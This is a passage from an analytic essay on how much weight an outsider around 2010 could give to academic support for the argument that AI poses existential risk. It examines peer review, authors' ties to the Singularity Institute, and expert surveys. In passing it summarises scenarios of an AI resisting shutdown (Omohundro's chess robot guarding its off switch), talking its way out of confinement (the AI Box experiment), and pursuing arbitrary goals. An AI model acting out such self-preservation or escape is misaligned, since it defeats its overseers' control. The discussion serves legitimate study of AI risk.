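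Some of this disagreement is harmless, because an editor may choose one referee for the mathematics and another for the history, and they will notice different things. The studies covered medicine, economics, law and the natural and social sciences, and Bornmann and colleagues had no category for philosophy. But agreement was not clearly higher in any field or period, and it was lower in the larger studies. Their paper came out in December 2010, too late for most of the outsiders in question, but every earlier survey of the subject had also found low agreement.

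Organisers of NeurIPS, a leading conference on machine learning, later measured the same problem by experiment. In 2014 and again in 2021 they sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. In the second experiment the reviewers did not know that anyone else was judging the same paper. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, compared the results:

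| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two complete reviews | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if both had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

About half the accepted papers would have been rejected by a different committee, but the decisions weren't random. In 2021, a paper that one committee had accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that the first had rejected. Acceptance was therefore real but not strong evidence of what a second group of experts would think. Even co-authors disagreed about a third of the time when Beygelzimer and colleagues asked them to rank the papers they had written together.

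Reviewers seem to be better at spotting weak papers than at recognising strong ones. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) counted how often papers submitted to the 2014 conference were cited over the next seven years. Among 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among 680 rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. Citations measure influence rather than truth, but the pattern suggests that acceptance mostly means a paper avoided obvious faults.

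Agreement among reviewers doesn't guarantee good judgment either. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers by their number of references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. The worry about Bostrom's 2002 referees is that people recruited from one mailing list might agree with each other more often than the NeurIPS committees did, because they had read the same books and made the same assumptions.

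### What a philosophy journal accepts

In many sciences, a wrong published result has a fair chance of being discovered because other researchers try to use it. Chalmers argued in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014) that philosophers have no comparable way of settling their larger disputes. His central claim was that philosophers have come to agree less on true answers to their big questions than mathematicians and natural scientists have on theirs.

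Chalmers compared two lists of problems. Of the 23 that David Hilbert set for mathematicians in 1900, he counted about ten as clearly solved and seven as partly solved. He found that philosophers had not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*, and had come close on almost none. He also used a 2009 survey of philosophers at 99 leading departments, about 47% of whom replied. On 23 of its 30 questions, the most popular answer had less than 60% support.

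An outsider in 2010 could have looked at that survey, which included a question about a teletransporter, a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a perfect copy somewhere else. Of those who replied, 36% thought the person would survive, 31% thought the person would die and the rest gave some other answer. Chalmers asked a similar question about uploading. His referees may well have disagreed about the answer, and one who thought uploading was death could still have recommended his discussion of it.

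Chalmers became famous for arguing that physical facts alone do not explain consciousness, although 57% of philosophers surveyed accepted or leaned towards the view that the mind is physical, and 27% the opposite view. Journals publish both him and his opponents because philosophy referees mainly ask whether an argument is clear, new and hard to answer.

Philosophers don't seem to treat publication as a strong reason to accept a paper's conclusion. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) notes that they publish far more than they used to but still don't converge on the big questions. The abstract for an LSE talk on the same theme, *are philosophers absurd*, calls them "notoriously sceptical about deferring to each other's published findings" and adds that most publications seem to increase disagreement. If specialists don't defer to their colleagues' published conclusions, an outsider has little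 reason to.

Publication in philosophy is still some evidence for a claim, but how much depends on the kind of claim. Chalmers thought that philosophers converge on smaller questions, and especially on negative claims, such as that knowledge is not simply justified true belief. Claim 3 is somewhat similar, since it denies that great intelligence guarantees decent aims. Good referees can tell whether such a claim is coherent and whether it has an obvious counterexample. They have no special ability to predict when human-level AI will arrive or how quickly it will improve, so their approval is much weaker evidence for claims 1 and 2.

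| Paper | Venue | Review | What a reader could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom 2002 | Small journal that he had co-founded | Anonymous referees, perhaps drawn from transhumanist circles | People already interested in the subject found it competent |
| Bostrom 2003 | Six pages in a conference volume | Unclear; possibly of the abstract only | The topic suited the conference |
| Omohundro 2008 | Ten pages in conference proceedings, as a workshop paper | Some selection; anonymous review doubtful | People trying to build general AI thought it worth discussing |
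| Chalmers 2010 | 59 pages in a specialist journal | Listed as peer reviewed; may have been invited | The argument was competent and interesting, whether or not its premises were true |

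## How independent the three authors were of the forums and of one another

Three people with academic records had defended parts of the argument. If they had all taken Yudkowsky's word for the important steps, their papers would have added little to what he had already put on the web, and an outsider should not have counted them as three separate opinions. Most of the evidence on this is in their own footnotes, acknowledgements and web pages, and a patient reader could have collected nearly all of it by the end of 2010.

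### Learning, relying and having a stake

Suppose a student learns a proof from her teacher and tells a friend that it is correct. The proof has been checked by a second person only if she worked through every line herself, rather than skipping the hard part because the teacher seemed sure of it. If the teacher has also promised her a job once a journal accepts the proof, the friend should wonder how hard she looked for mistakes.

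An author can depend on other people by learning an argument from them, relying on their judgement, or having a stake in their success. Learning an argument from someone does little to weaken an author's endorsement of it, since scholars get most of their ideas from others. But people who hear an argument and think it silly seldom write papers about it, so the authors an outsider sees are mostly those it convinced. Relying on someone's judgement or having a stake in their success weakens an endorsement much more, because the author may not have checked the claim or may not have wanted to find a fault in it.

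A citation is a sign of reliance only if the author leaves the reasoning to the source. If the author sets out the reasoning, readers can check it themselves, whoever thought of it first. Acknowledgements show contact but not agreement. In his 2010 paper, Chalmers thanked McDermott for comments, and McDermott then wrote one of the sceptical commentaries on it.

### Bostrom

Bostrom belonged to the movement that the forums grew out of. He was a member of the Extropians list, and according to Edge's short biography *Nick Bostrom*, he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Yudkowsky was on the same list by November 1996. That month he wrote to a stranger who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine, trying to interest him in the group (Yudkowsky 1996, *Nanotechnology*).

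Bostrom published "How Long Before Superintelligence?" in the *International Journal of Futures Studies* in 1998, two years before the Singularity Institute existed, so he did not get his interest in superintelligence from the Institute. Any influence between him and Yudkowsky in those years could have run in either direction.

Bostrom gave an early version of the 2002 paper as a talk in April 2001, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned mainly with nanotechnology. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he then asked Foresight's readers for comments and wondered whether it might become a white paper for the institute. He told them he had paid particular attention to the destructive uses of nanotechnology. If any group's worries shaped the paper, Foresight's probably did so more than Yudkowsky's.

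In 2002, Bostrom cited seven works on the creation of superintelligence, none of them by Yudkowsky. Moravec wrote three, Vinge, Kurzweil and Bostrom himself wrote one each, and the seventh was a discussion of Vinge's ideas by Hanson and others. But Bostrom did rely on Yudkowsky for the point that matters most for AI risk, how a superintelligence might go wrong. He gave one example and referred readers to Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI 0.9" for the analysis. This was apparently an early version of *Creating Friendly AI*, and it was on the Singularity Institute's own website.

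Bostrom also thanked thirteen people by name for their comments. They included Brian Atkins, who had founded the Institute with Yudkowsky, and Hanson, who had edited the journal that published the paper. But they also included John Leslie, a philosopher who had published a book on human extinction in 1996, so Bostrom had at least one critic who knew the subject from outside AI.

Two of the ten references in Bostrom's 2003 paper are to web pages by Yudkowsky. Bostrom cited *Creating Friendly AI* where he wrote that a superintelligence's top goal should be friendliness. His argument depends little on this citation, because he added that people still had to work out what friendliness meant and how to build it in.

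The other citation matters more. Bostrom wrote that there was "even some preliminary experimental evidence" that a confined superintelligence could talk its way out, and cited Yudkowsky's web page "The AI Box Experiment". Yudkowsky had played a confined AI and tried to talk another person into letting it out. Readers therefore had to trust his own report of an experiment in which a human stood in for the machine. But the argument does not depend on the experiment. Vinge had already argued that confinement would fail, and the common experience of being talked into something by a cleverer person makes that plausible.

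Two of the remaining references are to Bostrom's own work, and the other six are to Moravec, Vinge, Kurzweil, Hanson and two writers on nanotechnology, all of whom he had also cited in 2002. So the paper drew on a small group of writers on future technology. But Bostrom cited nobody for his most careful argument, that a rational agent would keep its top goal. He gave the reasoning in full, so a reader who had never heard of Yudkowsky could judge it.

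### Omohundro

Omohundro had established his reputation long before he wrote about the dangers of AI. According to Edge's *Steve Omohundro*, he earned a doctorate in physics at Berkeley, taught computer science at the University of Illinois, designed two programming languages, and built systems that learned to read lips and control robots. He could judge an argument about goal-seeking machines without help from the forums.

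Omohundro was close to the Singularity Institute by the time he published *The Basic AI Drives*. In October 2007, he announced in *The Singularity Summit 2007* (Omohundro 2007) that he was on its Advisory Board and that it was "doing important work". The month before, he had spoken to about 1,000 people at the Institute's conference in San Francisco, where he presented and handed out an earlier paper. In *Scientific Contributions*, he describes *The Basic AI Drives* as a more intuitive account of that paper, with some new points. The Institute's audience therefore heard the basic argument about six months before the workshop in Memphis did.

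Omohundro names Ben Goertzel as one of the Memphis volume's three editors, and an undated biography in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* lists Goertzel as the Institute's Director of Research. If Goertzel already had that job in early 2008, Omohundro and one of his editors both held positions at the same small non-profit.

Carl Shulman's comments led Omohundro to add to the paper. LessWrong's biography *Carl Shulman* describes him as a research fellow at the Institute who had previously worked for a hedge fund and a law firm. The biography is undated, so he may not yet have been on the Institute's staff in March 2008, but the Institute published his 2010 paper on Omohundro's argument, according to a reading list in EA Forum's *Basic AI drive*.

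Shulman's contributions made the argument weaker and more accurate. In 2008 he supplied the deterrence exception to Omohundro's claim about goals, and in 2010 he described when an AI would have less reason to fight.

Omohundro therefore depended on the Institute mostly in the sense that he had a stake in it. As an adviser who had lent it his name, he had some reason to want its subject to look important. But he may have joined the board because he already found the argument convincing, in which case the post did not cause his opinion. An outsider could not tell from the dates whether this was so.

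Like any author, Omohundro also had a stake in his own thesis. The biography on his website, Self-Aware Systems, says he "discovered the Basic AI Drives". That is generous, since Good had noticed by 1970 that a clever machine might arrange not to be switched off. But Omohundro derived the drives from economic theory and did not ask readers to accept them on anyone's authority. A sceptic can follow the chess robot example, and object to it, without knowing about anyone's board memberships.

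### Chalmers

The Institute did more to prompt Chalmers's paper than it did to prompt any of the others. Chalmers wrote that an invitation to speak at its 2009 Singularity Summit had spurred him to think further about the subject. Forbes reported in *The Transhumanists* (2009) that more than 800 people attended the event in New York, where a weekend ticket cost $498. Another speaker, the investor Peter Thiel, had given the Institute more than $100,000.

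Michael Vassar, who had become the Institute's president by February 2009, introduced the Summit and later commented on a draft of Chalmers's paper. In *Introducing Myself* (2009), a post on the website of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he said he would pay particular attention to publishing research on the potential and safety of advanced AI. Of the six people Chalmers thanked for their comments, two, Vassar and Shulman, had ties to the Institute at the time or soon afterwards.

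The other four included McDermott, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Hofstadter had organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000, and he doubted that such machines were only decades away. After the Summit, Chalmers presented the material at eight other places, including West Point, New York University and Oxford, so his argument reached audiences that the Institute had not assembled. The Summit itself also drew some outsiders. Its programme, *Singularity Summit 2009*, included speakers from the universities of Tennessee and Arizona, but also Anders Sandberg from the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford.

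Chalmers said his interest in these ideas began when he was a student, before he first heard the word "singularity" in 1997. His recollection is weak evidence that he made up his own mind, but his treatment of Yudkowsky's work is better evidence. He quoted Yudkowsky's version of the speed explosion and recommended his classification of the meanings of "singularity". But he rejected the kind of extrapolation from hardware improvements that Yudkowsky had used to forecast a singularity by 2021, and noted that Yudkowsky no longer endorsed it.

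Chalmers was not a neutral judge. He wrote that one of his aims was "exploring and perhaps strengthening the foundations on which these ideas rest", and that another was to bring them to the attention of philosophers and scientists. These aims suggest that he was sympathetic and wanted to see the best version of the argument. But he had much less at stake than Omohundro or Bostrom, because his reputation came from his work on consciousness and would survive if the ideas about the singularity turned out to be wrong.

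Chalmers was more independent on some claims than on others. He started from Good's argument for claim 2, that superintelligence would soon follow human-level AI, and rebuilt it himself, so his opinion on that claim counts as a separate one. On claim 4, that such a machine would be dangerous by default, he wrote a few sentences and cited Omohundro. His agreement should have added almost nothing to an outsider's confidence in claim 4 if the outsider had already taken *The Basic AI Drives* into account.

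### Who thought of the paperclips

Bostrom named no source for the paperclip maximiser in 2003, and for years most people credited it to him. If it came from Yudkowsky, readers who saw the example in both men's writing were not seeing two people reach it independently.

The earliest known mention of paperclips is in a message that Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians list in March 2003. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference that summer but must have written it earlier, so the dates do not settle who had the idea first. On Harris's podcast (Harris and Yudkowsky 2018, *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”*), Yudkowsky said that as far as he knew the idea was his, but added, "It could still be Bostrom." Somebody had searched the archives of the list where the idea plausibly began and found that Yudkowsky was the first person to mention paperclips there, though such a search cannot find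 private conversations.

LessWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer* entry first credited the idea to Bostrom, then to conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky in about 2003, and then to Yudkowsky's messages to the Extropians list. The second account is the most believable, given how much the two men had in common by then, though nobody has produced a record of such a conversation.

Yudkowsky has also said that people misunderstood the paperclip example. He meant that researchers might try to give a powerful AI a sensible goal, fail for technical reasons, and leave it with a more or less random one, which might happen to be making tiny molecular shapes that look like paperclips. He did not mean a factory's AI that takes its instructions too literally, because he thought researchers would never be foolish enough to tell a powerful machine to make paperclips.

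Bostrom's version is closer to this one than it seems, though people sometimes contrast the two. He wrote of well-meaning programmers who make a big mistake in designing the goal system, and did not say that they had asked for paperclips. He may have borrowed the example, but he left out Yudkowsky's reason for expecting the mistake, which is that installing any particular goal is hard. That reason was the more useful half, because it bears directly on claim 4, which Bostrom's paper did little to support.

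Claim 3 does not depend on who invented the paperclip maximiser, because a reader can check that the example is coherent just by thinking about it.

### Whether the movement manufactured its own credibility

Bostrom also helped Yudkowsky get published academically. According to Cato Unbound's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky wrote two chapters of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), one about AI and the other about biases in how people judge large risks. Bostrom was an editor of the book, as Metanexus' *Bostrom, Nick* notes, and he had been citing Yudkowsky since 2002. The chapters therefore mostly confirmed that Bostrom thought well of Yudkowsky, which was already clear from Bostrom's footnotes. An outsider might instead have taken them as a sign that Oxford's academics had looked at Yudkowsky's work and approved of it.

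Bostrom and Yudkowsky later became co-authors. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011), their draft chapter for a Cambridge University Press handbook, has one section on keeping AI safe as it approaches human intelligence. The chapter came too late to affect an outsider in 2010, but anyone counting supporters after that would have had even less reason to count the two men separately.

A critic could make a serious charge from these facts, that a small movement founded a journal, held conferences where its staff shared a platform with professors, printed its members' chapters in books that other members edited, and could then point to the results as evidence that academics took its ideas seriously. Some people in the movement did value the papers partly as credentials. The LessWrong summary *David Chalmers’ “The Singularity”* said that sympathetic authors would welcome a refereed paper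 by a prominent philosopher to cite.

New fields usually start this way. When only a few dozen people work on a subject, they have to review, edit and invite one another, because nobody else knows the material or wants the job. This is a good defence of the people involved, but it does not make them more likely to question an assumption they all share.

Members of this circle did disagree in public about important questions. Hanson was a research associate at Bostrom's institute, yet he spent weeks arguing against Yudkowsky's view of how abruptly a machine could improve itself. Yudkowsky's institute later published both sides as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). It also published Shulman's criticism of Omohundro. An organisation that cared only about appearances would have had little reason to publish either. But Hanson, Yudkowsky and Shulman all thought that machine intelligence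 deserved a great deal of attention, so their arguments did not test that assumption.

The charge is fair to the journal that published Bostrom's 2002 paper and to the Oxford chapters, because people who already took the ideas seriously decided what to print there. It is much less fair to Chalmers. The Institute gave him a reason to write, but it did not run the journal that published him, and he disagreed with its best-known researcher about when AI would arrive and about the prospects for making it provably friendly.

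## What other academics said, and whether their silence counted against the argument

Bostrom, Omohundro, Chalmers and Chalmers's commentators had all chosen to write about the argument, so they were a poor guide to what academics in general thought of it. An outsider around 2010 could instead look at what AI researchers had said when asked directly, and at how much space writers had given the danger in their books.

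### The panel at Asilomar

The best evidence against the argument came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on the long-term effects of AI, which he co-chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Tom Mitchell and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Few groups could have known more about the state of the field. The panel's instructions were to review concerns about losing control of intelligent machines, and they named Good and Vinge as people who had raised those concerns.

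One subgroup considered long-term outcomes and control, another shorter-term problems, and a third law and ethics. After several months of email and phone calls, 19 of the members met for two days in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of altering DNA. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, wrote that the two groups had only a sense of responsibility in common. The biologists had been dealing with a sudden advance, while AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

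Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control. The long-term subgroup suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely. It did not dismiss the subject altogether, since members also wanted more research on how to verify what complex systems will do, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so people could study how likely one was.

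An outsider could not have learned the reasons from the report. Horvitz and Selman mentioned "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" as something to share with the public, but they did not explain it. They called the report interim, and when a publisher reprinted *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* in a book three years later, the abstract still described the final report as not yet issued. But six members did present highlights in public in July 2009, in a one-hour session at IJCAI (2009), a leading AI conference.

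It is also unclear which arguments the panel had rejected. Horvitz and Selman named Kurzweil and referred to novels and films about robots that escape control. They did not name Bostrom or Omohundro, though both had published by then. The panel reviewed "prior writings" on the intelligence explosion, so some members may have read Bostrom and Omohundro. But a good reason to doubt a film about rebellious robots may not answer Omohundro's argument. *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), a post on Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's machine ethics blog, said that nobody from the machine ethics community had taken part.

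A summary of 25 people's opinions can also hide minority views. David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, told a Pittsburgh newspaper that machines would inevitably learn to design smarter versions of themselves, and called this an "incredibly dangerous scenario". If he already thought so in 2009, he did not share the scepticism his subgroup reported.

The panelists also had a stake in the answer, since public alarm could leave AI researchers with less money and freedom. Horvitz (2014) later asked in *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* whether anxiety about loss of control might slow or stop valuable research. The panelists' stake raises the same kind of worry as Omohundro's seat on the Singularity Institute's Advisory Board, so an outsider who discounted his testimony for that reason should have discounted the panel's somewhat too.

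In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalled a general feeling that the field needed careful study but no urgent action, and that the warnings came from outside AI and seemed alarmist. He added that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were at last beginning to see and hear. He mentioned no new argument about what superintelligent machines would want. This suggests that much of the doubt in 2009 was about whether AI was making progress (claim 1), and less about what would happen if it did. An outsider in 2010 could not have seen these slides, but the interim report already contained the remark about disappointing progress.

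Outsiders should still have given the panel some weight, because its members knew the programs of the day better than any philosopher did and had spent months on the question. The panel gave outsiders good reason to be less confident that human-level AI was near, and some reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. Horvitz and Selman did not discuss whether a superintelligence could have inhumane goals (claim 3), so the report gave much less reason to doubt that claim.

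### Thirty-seven experts by email

In 2011 Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong contributor, began emailing experts to ask what they thought of the risks from AI. He interviewed 37 people, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*. Their answers came a little late for the outsider, though most of them probably held much the same views a year earlier.

Kruel asked experts by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, assuming that no catastrophe interrupted progress. Twenty people answered in full, and their median dates were 2025, 2035 and 2070. They expected human-level AI sooner than many outsiders might have guessed, so claim 1 had support outside the forums.

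He also asked how likely human extinction was as a result of "badly done AI", which he defined as AI that could modify itself and that nobody had proved to be safe. Most respondents seem to have found extinction implausible. Their answers included these:

| Respondent | Chance of extinction from badly done AI |
|---|---|
| Pat Hayes | Zero; he called the whole idea ludicrous |
| Nils Nilsson | 0.01% this century |
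| Tim Finin | 0.001, or 0.1% |
| Brandon Rohrer | Below 1% |
| Peter Gacs | Near 1% |
| Michael Dyer | No figure; machines will certainly become dominant, and our survival will depend on whether they keep some of us |

The question assumes that the machine has been built, so a low answer should mean that it would probably be harmless, which would be direct testimony against claim 4. But several people also took into account when such a machine might be built. Paul Cohen put the chance near zero "from where I sit today", and John Tromp did not expect machines to match our ability to destroy ourselves in his lifetime. They may have meant only that dangerous machines were a long way off.

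Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, largely accepted claims 1 and 2 but saw very little danger of extinction. He gave a 50% chance that machines would do about 80% of human jobs at least as well as people by 2050, and he thought a machine at that level had a 90% chance of improving itself to superhuman ability within five years. Yet he put the chance of extinction this century at one in ten thousand. He still thought some research on making AI friendly should begin at once.

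The experts' reasons varied in quality. Peter Bentley thought a pot plant was more likely to take over the world. William Uther thought an off switch would usually deal with a machine that ran amok, but Omohundro's chess robot would have a reason to stop anyone from reaching the switch. Hayes imagined a superintelligent machine that answers questions and has no ambitions of its own, much the same as the tool that Karnofsky described the following year. The possibility of such a machine is a serious objection to Omohundro's argument.

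Some LessWrong readers complained that most of the experts did not seem to know Omohundro's argument. They were probably right, but Kruel doubted that reading it would have changed many minds. He found the paper unconvincing because he thought Omohundro had assumed the kind of machine that would behave dangerously.

Kruel's sample was far from random. He wrote to well-known researchers, people he found by searching for particular topics, and people readers suggested. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he said that most of those he had written to had not replied. Of the 27 respondents whose predicted dates were detailed enough for a later dataset, AI Impacts classed 10 as researchers on artificial general intelligence, who are likely to be optimistic about when it will arrive. Kruel also changed the wording between rounds, partly because many people objected to the phrase "human-level".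 He later added "within 100 years" to his question about extinction, which at first had no time limit.

Others answered only in private. One expert told Kruel he did not know enough to give a firm opinion publicly, but might say more in a bar. Another, whom Kruel paraphrased anonymously, knew the Singularity Institute and thought its people highly intelligent and well-meaning but naive about the nature of thinking. A third said the risks had to be taken seriously, but that many people had made frightening and mostly unfounded speculations about them.

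Schmidhuber was more alarming than most. He thought rapid self-improvement to superhuman intelligence was likely within a few decades, and that attempts to ensure that all AIs were friendly "seem doomed", since people would give such machines many different goals. An outsider could have cited him both for claim 2 and against the Institute's programme (claim 6).

### Books, a survey and a textbook

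Several eminent people had also written about the end of the world, mostly with other dangers in mind, though advocates could easily give the impression that they were all worried about AI. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave civilisation about an even chance of surviving the century in his 2003 book *Our Final Century*. He mentioned superintelligent machines but was far more worried about engineered diseases. The American judge Richard Posner discussed intelligent robots briefly in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), but he chose asteroids, particle accelerators, global warming and bioterrorism for detailed study. Both men supported Bostrom's general point that people neglect existential risks, but neither offered much evidence that AI was among the worst of them.

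Rees also wrote the foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 Oxford volume that included Yudkowsky's two chapters, and Posner contributed a chapter. An outsider who counted the two books and the volume as three separate endorsements would have counted Rees and Posner twice. The volume has more than twenty chapters, on subjects such as supervolcanoes, pandemics and nuclear war. Only one, by Yudkowsky, is mainly about AI, and the specialists on volcanoes and pandemics had not vouched for that chapter.

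In July 2008 Bostrom's institute held a conference on global catastrophe in Oxford, and Anders Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed the participants. The median estimate was a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the same as for weapons made by nanotechnology and higher than for any other danger on the list. The median for extinction from any cause was 19%. Kruel's respondents mostly gave lower figures, even though he asked them to assume that somebody had built a self-improving machine without proof of its safety. Much of the difference must come from who was surveyed, since people who travel to a conference on global catastrophe presumably find the subject more pressing than their colleagues do.

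The most useful sign of attention from inside the field was the third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, published at the end of 2009 with a 2010 copyright date. In a section near the end on the ethics and risks of AI, they listed six concerns, from lost jobs to the possibility that success in AI would mean the end of the human race. The 2003 edition had already included that last concern, but Russell and Norvig now added a discussion of Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and Omohundro's paper, and repeated Omohundro's warning that even a chess program could be dangerous.

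Russell and Norvig did not endorse the whole argument. They thought it was a leap to extrapolate from rapid progress to a singularity, because other technologies had eventually levelled off. Their textbook was also not entirely independent of the forums, since Yudkowsky had talked with Norvig, who was mostly interested in how to specify a machine's goals. Still, two leading AI researchers thought the worry about goals was sound enough to teach to students. That was better evidence on claim 4 than anything in Rees or Posner, and because it came from within AI, it partly offset the panel.

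### Hanson and Yudkowsky on whose opinion counts

Later in 2009, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on LessWrong about what to make of academics who disagreed. Hanson had heard AI experts disagree in informal conversations, but he would not name them. Yudkowsky replied that, apart from Hanson, Bostrom and Bostrom's colleagues, he knew of no academic who had even tried to consider his arguments. He felt little need to explain why people disagreed if they had not read his arguments.

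Hanson then raised the AAAI panel. Yudkowsky respected Horvitz but pointed out that the report listed no arguments. He wanted what he called a modular analysis, in which a critic breaks the claim into parts and says which one fails. Because the report had no such analysis, he suspected that the panelists had merely exchanged snap judgements. He gave Chalmers's talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit as an example of a modular analysis, and said he would have owed Chalmers a serious reply if Chalmers had reached different conclusions about how fast AI would take off.

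Hanson found it hard to believe that such a panel had reviewed writings on the intelligence explosion and missed the central idea, that a more intelligent system might improve itself faster. He thought that distinguished people's disagreement counts even when they don't give their reasons. He also complained that Yudkowsky had made it hard to exchange reasons, because he had not put his main arguments in a compact form, sent them to standard journals or asked the panelists what they thought. Yudkowsky replied that if Horvitz asked, he would send the Oxford chapter and then organise the blog posts, but that senior researchers would probably ignore him even if he made a huge effort.

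In his blog post *Contrarian Excuses*, Hanson argued that unconventional views are less accurate on average than standard ones, so a neutral outsider should usually give them a lower probability, though perhaps one high enough to justify looking further. He thought contrarians who want a higher probability should point to some sign outsiders can see that correlates with being right. Among the excuses he rejected is that few people who have studied the contrarians' work disagree with it. Critics have less patience than supporters for reading hundreds of pages, so the people who finish are mostly supporters, and if some critics do finish, the contrarians can always write more.

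That excuse is uncomfortably close to Yudkowsky's position. *Creating Friendly AI* was as long as a book, and his blog posts were much longer in total. Someone who decides after ten pages that an idea is hopeless may be right, even without reading the rest.

Yudkowsky had a stronger case when he objected that the panel gave no reasons. An expert's verdict is useful even without reasons because there is probably some good thinking behind it, but it is less useful the less sign there is of that thinking. However, he stated his rule, to attend to arguments rather than authority, for people who are already "inside a science" and have "enough expertise to evaluate the arguments". The outsider in 2010 was not in that position. Yudkowsky could search the argument for mistakes and wait for Horvitz to find one, while an outsider who ignored the panel would have had to rely more on other people's authority,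 probably Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's.

Hanson's principle needs a limit too, because eminent AI researchers are not equally qualified on every part of the question. In 2009 a researcher who built robots knew how badly they coped with an untidy room, which is relevant to when human-level AI will arrive. But nobody had experience of a machine cleverer than its designers. The panelists had to reason from general principles, as Chalmers did, about whether such a machine would improve itself quickly or leave people alone. A reader would want to see that reasoning.

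Hanson's complaint about journals was fair as a criticism of Yudkowsky, but less so of the argument as a whole. By the end of 2009 a professor could have read Bostrom's paper on superintelligence and Omohundro's in an afternoon, without reading any blogs. Critics therefore had something short to respond to, which weakens Yudkowsky's explanation for the lack of informed critics. But few professors would have come across either paper where it was published.

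### When silence is evidence

Apart from the panelists, Kruel's correspondents and a few authors, most academics had said nothing. Sceptics could take this silence as a quiet rejection, and supporters could point out that nobody had refuted the argument. Neither inference is safe without knowing roughly how often academics would have spoken up.

If a chemist announced a cheap cure for a common disease, hundreds of laboratories would have a reason to test it, and those that succeeded would publish. Five years of silence would therefore be strong evidence that the cure didn't work. Suppose a scientist who had looked into it would publish something with 80% probability if it worked and 10% if it didn't. The probability of silence from that scientist is then 20% if the cure works and 90% if it doesn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22.

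An academic who read Omohundro in 2008 and found him convincing had much less reason to publish. There was no experiment to run and no obvious journal to write for, and colleagues might have laughed. Suppose 12% of such readers would publish something if the argument was sound and 10% if it was not. Silence would then be about 0.98 times as likely if the argument was sound as if it was not (0.88 ÷ 0.90), so one reader's silence is almost no evidence either way. These figures are illustrative, but some experts would not give Kruel their opinions in public, which suggests that reluctance to speak was common.

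Most academics had never read the papers, so their silence didn't count against the argument. People who have not heard of an argument are silent whether or not it is sound, which makes their likelihood ratio exactly one, however many of them there are. Even a ratio of 0.98 would matter if it applied to a thousand academics, but an outsider could apply it only to those who knew the argument.

So the general silence was very weak evidence against the argument, and the lack of refutations was equally weak evidence for it. Silence counted for more when it came from people with an obvious reason to speak. Economists who study growth, for example, could have examined the proportionality thesis with their usual tools, and a specialist who found it convincing would have had an important subject with few competitors. Hanson, an economist, did address the question of speed in his debate with Yudkowsky.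 An outsider should have given his stated reasons, and the panel's stated doubts, far more weight than everyone else's silence.

### Expert opinion in 2025 and 2026

Enough academics now discuss AI risk that outsiders no longer have to guess what silence means. In a late-2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, since published in a leading AI journal, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as human extinction. In October 2025 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Bengio also chairs the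 International AI Safety Report, which about a hundred experts produce with the backing of some thirty governments. Its 2025 and 2026 editions treat loss of control as a serious subject on which experts disagree. Critics have also become more specific, and philosophers such as Thorstad now publish the kind of premise-by-premise objections that Yudkowsky asked for in 2009.

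## How other startling claims with respectable papers turned out

An outsider could judge how much academic support was worth by looking at how earlier claims with such support turned out. Choosing only failures or only successes would skew the answer, so each claim below meets the same three conditions: it was startling, most of the relevant discipline doubted it, and scholars with real credentials defended it in reviewed journals or scholarly books.

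### Doomsday in *Mind*

The closest comparisons are two arguments that Bostrom published in more selective journals than the ones that published his AI papers. Like the AI papers, they are based on reasoning from a few premises, without experiments.

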